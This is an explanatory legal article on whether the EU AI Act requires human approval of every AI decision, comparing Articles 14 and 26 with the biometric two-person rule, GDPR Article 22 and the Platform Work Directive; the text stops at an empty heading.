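# Does the EU AI Act require a human in the loop for every decision?

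## The claim, and which AI systems the oversight rules cover

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. Its rules depend on a system's level of risk. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, imposes disclosure duties on certain others, and leaves most AI largely unregulated. One of the high-risk requirements is human oversight, which means that people watch over a system in use and have the means to understand it and intervene. Article 14 covers how companies must build high-risk systems so that oversight is possible, and Article 26 covers what the organisations using them must do.

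The EU AI Act has no general rule that a person must approve every decision an AI system makes, contrary to the claim that it requires a "human in the loop". Its oversight articles cover only high-risk systems, and require that people be able to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system. Only a few narrow provisions require approval before anyone acts on an output, chiefly for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database.

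### Where the phrase comes from

If the claim were literally true, an employer that screens CVs with AI would need a person to approve every rejection before it was sent. The written versions of the claim that can be traced come from vendors. DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, an undated web page from a Dresden data protection firm, includes an AI-generated summary that calls human in the loop "a binding design requirement". The same summary lists the abilities to interpret outputs, intervene and halt the system, so the phrase may just be shorthand for those. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, criticises much of the discussion of Article 14 for centring on the presence of a human reviewer. These sources don't show how many people believe the claim.

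The phrase had a definition in EU policy before the Act existed. It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a non-binding document by experts whom the Commission had appointed. They distinguished three models of oversight:

- **Human in the loop:** people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it once it runs.
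- **Human in command:** people control the system as a whole, including the choice of whether to use it at all.

The experts added, in a passage reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". The vendor Tappass points out that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, might make fifty decisions in one session, and calls human review of each one impractical. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, illustrates human in command with a system that decides on pay rises. Nobody examines the individual decisions, and people check only that the results as a whole stay within a set level of parity.

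The everyday meaning of "human in the loop" has changed since the 2019 definition. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes it as a setup in which the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects before anything happens. A person therefore steps in at every decision, whereas the expert group's definition meant only that a person could. The claim about the AI Act uses the stronger, everyday sense. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 contains the phrase.

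### Two routes into the high-risk category

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer that runs applications through it is a deployer.

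Article 6 determines which AI systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, is the fullest official reading of that article. Article 6 applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Some automated decision-making software falls outside that definition and so outside the Act. Software that meets it can qualify as high-risk by two routes.

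Article 6(1) sets out the product-safety route. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must also need a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery is no longer under the main regime, and the Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation. For the remaining products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives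 equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit individual requirements of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26.

The listed-use route, through Article 6(2) and Annex III, is the one that matters for most decisions about people. Annex III covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
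5. essential private and public services and benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Under Annex III, a system in one of these areas can be high-risk only if it is meant for a use listed for that area. For employment, the listed uses include recruiting and selecting people, which covers CV-sorting software. For essential services, they include assessing a person's creditworthiness. Software that rates companies from their balance sheets is not covered, because the entry applies only to natural persons.

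Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them, and a general-purpose product with no consistent limits on its use can count as high-risk. Under Article 25, a deployer that turns an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

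### The exemptions, and why profiling cancels them

Some systems perform a task on the Annex III list but have little effect on the outcome. Article 6(3) lets their providers exempt them if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
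- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

Only systems on the listed-use route can qualify for this exemption. The provider makes the assessment itself, but must document it and register the system in an EU database.

The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly, and its examples show that a small difference in what a system does can remove the exemption. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that labels documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that judgement could influence the decision. In a public benefits office, a tool that gives the official references to the relevant legal provisions can count as preparatory, but not if it recommends an outcome in the individual case. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into modules that seem harmless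 on their own, since the Commission would assess the combination as a whole, including linked AI agents.

A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if its task is modest enough that it would otherwise be exempt. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or behaviour. Scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is clearly profiling, but sorting people by age or height need not be, because it involves no prediction or judgement about them. The rule also covers profiling of recruiters. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that checks a firm's recruitment decisions for inconsistencies. It could be exempt as pattern detection, but it loses the exemption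 because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

### What a spam filter or a chatbot must do

An ordinary spam filter is not listed in Annex III and is not a safety component of a regulated product. Its provider therefore has no duty under Article 14 to build in human oversight, and the company using it has no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, labels this bottom tier "not regulated". That is nearly right, but the Act's bans apply to AI of any kind, and Article 4 requires all providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The Digital Omnibus softened the literacy duty, so nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

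A customer-service chatbot that answers questions about deliveries or opening hours carries the same light duties and one more. Article 50 requires that people can tell they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not defer it (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). If the chatbot generates its text, its provider must also mark the output as artificial. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Article 50 does not require a person to read each reply.

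Whether the oversight rules cover a chatbot depends on what it does. If a bank's chatbot also assesses customers' creditworthiness for loans, the rules apply to that function because it is on the Annex III list.

### Adding a reviewer does not remove the high-risk label

Conversely, a company cannot take its system out of the high-risk category by having a person check the output. The belief that it can reflects an attitude described by Walter, an expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP: too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

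Paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft guidelines address whether human review affects a system's classification. According to paragraph 70, classification under Annex III depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. A human reviewer does not change that purpose, and so does not change the classification. In the European Commission's account, once a system is classified as high-risk, making human oversight possible is one of its provider's obligations.

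Paragraph 71 gives human involvement a small role in the exemption. Human involvement can help a provider show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or only improves work a person has finished. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A CV-ranking tool that leaves every hiring decision to a manager is still high-risk, because the ranking influences the manager's choice and involves profiling.

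These paragraphs are only persuasive, because the guidelines are not binding even in final form and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final text by the end of the year. No adopted version appears to have been published by the autumn. On this point, though, the draft closely follows Article 6, which classifies systems by their use and contains no general exemption for human review.

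### When the rules start to apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators cited late technical standards as one reason. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

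The postponement did not change the content of the oversight rules. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, has none of the marks that flag the Omnibus's additions and amendments. The Omnibus's list of changes skips from Article 25 to Article 27, so Article 26 also keeps its original wording.

The delay also extends an exemption for systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, this test applies to the type and model, not the individual copy, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling the same unchanged model after it. A private employer could therefore buy a CV-screening tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article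 26, provided that the tool first went on sale before 2 December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly since. Data protection law would still apply to that employer. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

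## What Article 14 says: people must be able to intervene

Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems that people can oversee. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the article has five paragraphs. The first four apply to every high-risk system, and none of them requires a person to approve an output before it is used. The fifth does require approval, but only for remote biometric identification.

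### Design, aim and proportion

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Thorough testing before launch is therefore not enough if nobody can control the system afterwards. Oversight that exists only on paper also falls short, because it is not effective. Melanie Fink, a scholar of EU law, groups the Act's requirements for effective oversight under three headings, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026): the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and the environment they work in. The headings do not include the number of outputs a person approves. A person who is allowed to stop the system but cannot tell when to do so lacks comprehension.

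Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. An engineer who has never approved an output but notices a fault and shuts the system down does much more to serve that aim than a reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs an hour without reading them.

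Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a stop control. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as always keeping a trained controller on shift. A single approval rule for all high-risk systems would fit badly with a requirement that varies by system. The legislators named the level of autonomy as a factor, which shows they accepted that some of these systems would do more on their own than others.

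If a system's mistakes are grave and hard to undo, human approval of each output may be the only measure that matches the risk, and the provider could then specify it as a task for the deployer. Paragraph 3 can therefore lead to case-by-case approval for a particular system, but because of that system's risks, not its high-risk label.

### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 is about the people to whom the deployer assigns oversight. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

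- **(a)** to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions
- **(b)** to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- **(c)** to interpret the output correctly
- **(d)** to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
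- **(e)** to intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure

The word "enabled" describes a power to override the system in any situation, not a duty to review every situation. Similarly, a shop manager who can refund any purchase does not have to examine every purchase. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" means that even the powers can vary from one system to another. In a summary that is not legally binding, the European Commission says people "must be able to monitor, interpret, and override the system".

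Two details in the list suggest that a person need not approve every output before it takes effect. The overseer must be able to reverse an output, but someone who had approved every output in advance would need that power only to correct their own mistakes. Point (b) also mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. This implies that other high-risk systems do something else, possibly including making decisions themselves.

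The Act's preamble supports this reading. Its recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to Recital 73, high-risk systems should include mechanisms that help the overseer make informed decisions "if, when and how to intervene". The word "if" implies that the overseer may also choose not to intervene. Where appropriate, the systems should also have built-in operational constraints that they cannot override, which apply to every output without a person checking each one.

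Baum and Laux (2026) draw the same distinction conceptually in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They use "human in the loop" in the strong sense, for a person whose contribution is needed for any decision to be made. They compare that person to a gate, and compare someone who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself to a switch. The line between the two falls between neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. On one step the computer acts if a person approves, and on the next it acts unless a person vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux class human oversight with the switch, because an overseer can intervene "without being involved in every individual decision". In their view, someone who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. Their paper proposes concepts, and they say they do not aim to explain the Act's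 own terms, so it makes the reading more coherent but does not settle what the law means.

Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system, which an override button in an empty control room would not allow, and Article 26 obliges deployers to assign people to the task. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and AI oversight, therefore goes too far in saying that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition, under which at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The definition comes from a paper on automated decision-making in general and is not an interpretation of Article 14, but even it calls for intervention only when necessary.

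### The contrast with paragraph 5

Paragraph 5 forbids deployers to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with an exception for some policing and border uses. The legislators therefore knew how to require human approval, but nothing in paragraphs 1 to 4 has the form they used here, "no action or decision is taken ... unless". They also introduced this requirement with the words "in addition". Recital 73 calls it "enhanced" and justifies it by the serious consequences of an incorrect biometric match, a reason that does not extend to high-risk AI in general.

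The first four paragraphs of Article 14 don't expressly require a person to confirm every output of a high-risk system. The closest provision, point (d), only gives a person the power to reject an output. This weakens the stricter reading, under which one person must already confirm every output and paragraph 5 only raises the number to two for biometric identification. The words "in addition" in paragraph 5 are compatible with that reading, but the rule for one person would have to appear in the earlier paragraphs.

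Two other sources count against the reply. Article 26(10) bars police from taking decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded footage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe this ban as coming "on top of" the oversight requirement in Article 14. If Article 14 already required a person's judgement in every decision, the ban would add little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a decision can still count as automated under EU data protection law even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2). They discuss only those two provisions, but they assume that a company can comply with them without a person contributing meaningfully to each decision.

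The contrast with paragraph 5 is good evidence that Article 14 has no general rule requiring human approval. Paragraph 3 may still require approval for a particular system, and other laws may require it for a particular decision. The inference from paragraph 5 is untested because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Commission wrote in its May 2026 draft that it was preparing separate guidelines to clarify the requirements for high-risk systems and deployers' other duties, including human oversight.

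### An invented example: a valve in a gas network

The difference between the two readings is clearest where a system has to act faster than a person can, and the high-risk category clearly includes such systems. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of gas or electricity, and in the European Commission's draft that can include a system that itself triggers a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also lists AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk. The examples that are not high-risk include a tool that only warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, partly because it does not act by itself. The distinction is not strict, since the page also counts as high-risk an anomaly detector that supports operators' decisions about the grid.

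Suppose that a gas distributor, which its government has designated as a critical entity, installs an AI component that reads pressure and flow sensors. When the component infers that a main has burst, it closes the valves on either side within two seconds. No other safety system would isolate the pipe. A controller would need about three minutes to study the readings and approve the closure, and gas would be escaping the whole time. The distributor could still give its controllers all five abilities:

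| Ability in Article 14(4) | How the controllers have it |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | The provider's documents give the rate of false closures and the kinds of leak that the component misses. A live display shows every closure and any failing sensor. |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes false alarms, and the display shows the raw readings beside the component's conclusion. |
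| (c) Interpret the output | After a closure, the display shows which readings caused it, so a controller can tell a burst main from a broken sensor. |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Controllers can reopen the valves after a check. They can also take the component out of use on a section where engineers are about to lower the pressure for repairs. |
| (e) Intervene or stop | A stop control switches the component off, passes the valves to manual control and lowers the pressure in the main to a safe level. |

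Nobody approves a closure in advance or can prevent a wrong one during those two seconds. Baum and Laux discuss a similar case, a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct the braking as it happens, but a person can set its sensitivity and trigger distances beforehand and revise them after seeing how the car behaves. Walter, the expert IAPP quotes, also counts adjusting a system's risk settings as part of the basic meaning of oversight. Baum and Laux do not treat limits set in advance as always sufficient, because their definition of an overseer also requires someone in a position to monitor the system and intervene. The gas controllers meet that condition because they watch the network and can reopen the valves.

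Whether this amounts to effective oversight depends on facts the table leaves out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, including how often people have to intervene, how much effort it takes, how urgent it is and what harm a wrong intervention could do. If the component closes valves four times a year, the controllers can investigate every closure. If it closes them two hundred times a day, the controllers won't have time to use the five abilities, and the provider would struggle to show that people can oversee the system effectively, as paragraph 1 requires.

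The stakes can also differ within the same network. Wrongly cutting off a hospital's heating is worse than wrongly cutting off an empty warehouse's, and reopening the valve later does not undo the harm. A provider might therefore let the component close most valves immediately but require a controller's approval to cut off the hospital or to reopen any valve. Similarly, the car in Baum and Laux's example brakes without the driver's confirmation but needs it to change lanes.

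### How Spain's AI agency reads the article

The non-binding guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, supports both readings. It repeats the 2019 expert group's doubts about intervening in every decision cycle. Under the guide, the deployer also chooses the system's level of autonomy, with a human in the loop or on the loop depending on the use, and the provider builds the technical means for either. AESIA presents this choice as the way to implement points (d) and (e) of paragraph 4. If Article 14 required human approval of every output, the deployer would not have this choice.

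In its advice on how to choose, however, AESIA strongly favours approval. For high-risk uses, it says that having a person validate each action is "usually necessary", even when there are many actions. It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because harm to people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In both of its worked examples, a person approves each decision. A doctor validates or adjusts every dose that a smart insulin pump proposes, and an official sets the amount for each family when a system is used to award social aid. Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a record of what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did.

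The reasons for these recommendations are specific to the two examples. A wrong insulin dose could injure the patient at once, while the aid system only proposes amounts and its work is not urgent. Neither reason applies to the gas valve, where delay is dangerous. AESIA also defines "human on the loop" more narrowly than the 2019 experts did, as stepping in after the system has acted. Its doubts therefore do not necessarily apply to someone who monitors a system live and can stop it.

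The guide is therefore better evidence of what AESIA considers good practice for serious decisions about individuals than of what Article 14 requires. Ignoring it could still be risky for a Spanish deployer. A deployer that lets a high-risk system decide on benefits without a person validating each award should expect to explain why its oversight is commensurate with the risk.

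## The case for a human in each decision, and the rules that require one

A defender of the claim can start with Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively". Suppose an employer's CV-screening system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. Nothing flags the error, and the applicant gets the same email as everyone else who was rejected. The overseer can override the output "in any particular situation", but only for rejections they have looked at. The defender argues that oversight of decisions like this is effective only if a person sees each case before the decision takes effect. The gas valve is different because the controllers' display shows every closure.

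Other EU laws add to this case. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), an essay by Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, describes keeping a human in the loop as the primary safeguard against the risks of automation in the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It also cites the Court of Justice's view that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" when an automated process interferes with fundamental rights. A court that took this view could interpret "effectively" strictly, and AESIA's advice on decisions about individuals already leans toward a strict interpretation.

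Hidden errors are a good reason to have a human review every decision for some systems, and Article 14(3) allows for that. They don't justify requiring it for all systems, because reviewing every case is not always the best way to find such errors. The employer could instead have a recruiter reassess a random sample of rejections without seeing the system's scores. A recruiter who had to click through two thousand rejections a day might well catch fewer mistakes. Schwemer and Koivisto themselves warn that overseers can easily become "mere rubber stampers".

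The argument from other laws depends on what those laws require. They apply to different organisations and require human involvement at different points, and some allow an automated decision before a person is involved.

### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a human in every decision. The duty formally falls on the provider, whose oversight measures must ensure that the deployer doesn't act on a biometric match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule applies to deployers through the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires them to follow.

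The two people are needed only when the deployer wants to act on a match. A system could compare ten thousand faces with a watchlist without anyone looking at the results or confirming the faces that did not match. If it flagged a visitor, two people would have to check the identification before the deployer could remove that person from the building.

The rule doesn't cover one-to-one identity checks, such as unlocking a phone with a face or comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo, because these only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a passport gate counts as remote biometric identification if it also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database.

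Some searches of a whole database also fall outside remote identification, because the person being identified takes an active part. In one of the draft's stadium examples, a camera at the entrance checks people against a list of banned fans. This is not remote identification if they have to step in front of the camera to get in. In another, cameras in the walls record an incident and the operator later compares the faces with a database, which is remote identification. Telling people about the cameras does not count as their active involvement. The category also includes some low-stakes uses, such as a broadcaster's system that finds public figures in its archive.

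Under Recital 73, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two-person check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people can come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them can be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. A security guard and a colleague at another site could therefore each examine the match on a screen and record a conclusion. If the colleague accepted the guard's conclusion without looking at the match, the verifications would not seem to be separate.

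The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), already required at least two people to verify and confirm an identification. During the negotiations, legislators added the word "separately", the conditions on competence, training and authority, and an exception to the rule.

Under that exception, the two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception must come from law, so a police force cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff. The rest of Article 14 still applies even when the exception is granted. The Act's strictest approval rule can therefore be lifted in areas where a false match may cause someone to lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country.

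### Police need more than the match

For police, two other provisions partly fill that gap. The Act bans police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even in those cases, under Article 5(3), police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Article 26(10), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, has the same rule for "post-remote" identification, which means searching recorded material.

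Article 26(10) also contains an authorisation rule, which is easy to confuse with the rule on decisions. Police who use such a system for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person must request approval from a judge or a suitable administrative authority within 48 hours. The approval covers the search, not each match, and police do not need it to initially identify a potential suspect from facts linked to the offence. In its draft, the European Commission interprets the rule on decisions more broadly, as covering every law enforcement use of these systems.

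Both provisions concern the grounds for a decision, not the number of reviewers, so a second look at the same two photographs may not be enough. The draft says that further analysis could establish whether the person was somewhere else or cannot be the person sought for some other reason. In one of its examples, police investigating a terrorist incident get a ranked list of possible matches and have to corroborate them with other evidence. Two officers who agreed that a face matched would satisfy Article 14(5), but they could still breach Article 26(10) if they arrested the person on that basis alone.

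Both rules bind law enforcement authorities. If national law exempts an asylum office from the two-person check, Article 26(10) applies in its place only if the office is acting as a law enforcement authority. Otherwise, an asylum seeker would have to rely on the general oversight rules and data protection law.

Of the AI Act's three biometric rules, only Article 5(3) already applies. Article 5 took effect in February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds new bans to Article 5 but leaves paragraph 3 unchanged. Articles 14(5) and 26(10) start to apply on 2 December 2027. Because of the exemption for systems already on the market, a police force with an older, unchanged system may have until August 2030, and a private stadium with one may never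 come under Article 14(5).

In the meantime, the EU's data protection directive for police and other law enforcement, Directive (EU) 2016/680, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The AI Act's rules for biometric matches are stricter because they have no such exception.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

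The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and its Article 22 is the EU's broadest rule on automated decisions about people. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data.

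There are three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that can rely on either exception may let software refuse a loan, and an employee has to look at the refusal only if the applicant asks. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

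Article 22 therefore gives an organisation two ways to comply. It can involve a person meaningfully before the decision, so that the decision is no longer solely automated, or it can rely on an exception and offer human intervention afterwards. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a person's involvement is meaningful only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

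### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. The case, C-634/21, involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A woman whose loan application was refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that it merely supplied the scores and its customers made the decisions.

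The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in people's protection. The bank might escape Article 22 because an employee had signed the refusal, and SCHUFA might escape it because it had not refused the loan. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

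SCHUFA is the best legal support for the idea that a person must really decide. Scoring can still count as an automated decision when an employee nearly always follows the score. But the court was interpreting the GDPR and left its three exceptions in place, so the judgment does not require a person to approve every score. The court also did not address Article 14 of the AI Act, which legislators had not yet adopted.

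### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider digital package. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. The main dispute is about the contract exception. If a bank employee could assess a loan application, then arguably automating the decision is never "necessary" for the contract. The Commission wanted to make clear that the exception can apply even when a person could have made the decision.

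The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, at first resisted the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council draft that left Article 22 as it was. EDRi had feared that the Commission's version would let companies justify automated decisions more easily in contracts.

By April the presidency of the Council had brought back part of the idea. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on a compromise text, says the new version keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. A recital clarifies that, for contracts, automation need not be the only possible way to take the decision.

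The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Until the institutions adopt a final text, the current Article 22 applies. The April compromise would make it easier to rely on the contract exception but would not remove the general prohibition.

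### Suspending a platform worker's account

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, has a rule much closer to the everyday meaning of "human in the loop". It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers, whether employed or self-employed. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that harms them to an equivalent degree.

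Software can still flag a driver for suspected fraud and recommend a suspension, but a person must make the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. Article 11 also entitles the worker to written reasons and to request a review by the platform. The directive does not specify how closely the person must examine each case. After SCHUFA, a platform whose staff confirmed every recommended suspension within seconds would be taking a legal risk.

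Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds private companies only through such laws, so in a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce Article 10(5) directly against the platform.

### How separate rules become one misconception

An invented delivery company shows how these rules can blur together. It uses software for five tasks, and the law gives people a different role in each:

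| What the software does | Main rule on human involvement | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Offers jobs to couriers based on their past behaviour | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the power to override it |
| Compares a courier's selfie with the courier's own registered photo | None in Article 14(5), because the check is one-to-one | Nothing under that rule |
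| Recommends suspending a courier whose selfie did not match | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Take the decision |
| Refuses a customer's application to pay in instalments | GDPR, Article 22 | Take a meaningful part in the decision or, if the contract or consent exception applies, intervene on request |
| Removes a customer's review as abusive | Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Supervise the handling of any complaint |

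Only the suspension always needs a person's decision before it takes effect, and that rule is not in the AI Act. But a manager who attended one training session on all five tasks could easily conclude that "the AI Act requires a human in the loop", because the Act is the law with "AI" in its name and has an article headed "Human oversight".

Verfassungsblog's essay applies "human in the loop" to any process in which human involvement is important but not exclusive. By that definition, the phrase fits every row of the table except the selfie check, but it misleads readers who take it to mean prior approval. The essay distinguishes oversight, intervention and review, and notes that a right to human review implies that everything before the review may be automated. It also suggests consolidating the scattered provisions to define the three terms more clearly.

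A company that treats the two laws as one can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that it needs no human involvement because its system is not high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on the AI Act's categories, or even on whether the software is AI. Suppose a lender's program automatically rejects everyone whose income is below a fixed sum. A program that only applies rules written by people falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. The refusals are still solely automated decisions about people's access to credit, so the lender must either involve a person meaningfully or meet the conditions of an exception. The gas valve system, by contrast, is high-risk under the AI Act, but Article 22 does not apply because closing the valve is not a decision about a person based on their data.

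## What deployers must do under Article 26, and when that means reviewing each case

Article 26 has no rule about what a person must do before a decision takes effect, except in its paragraph on police searches of recorded footage. A deployer may still have to review every case, because the provider's instructions for use can require it. If the instructions leave the choice open, the deployer must judge whether its oversight can be effective without a person reviewing each case.

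### The duties

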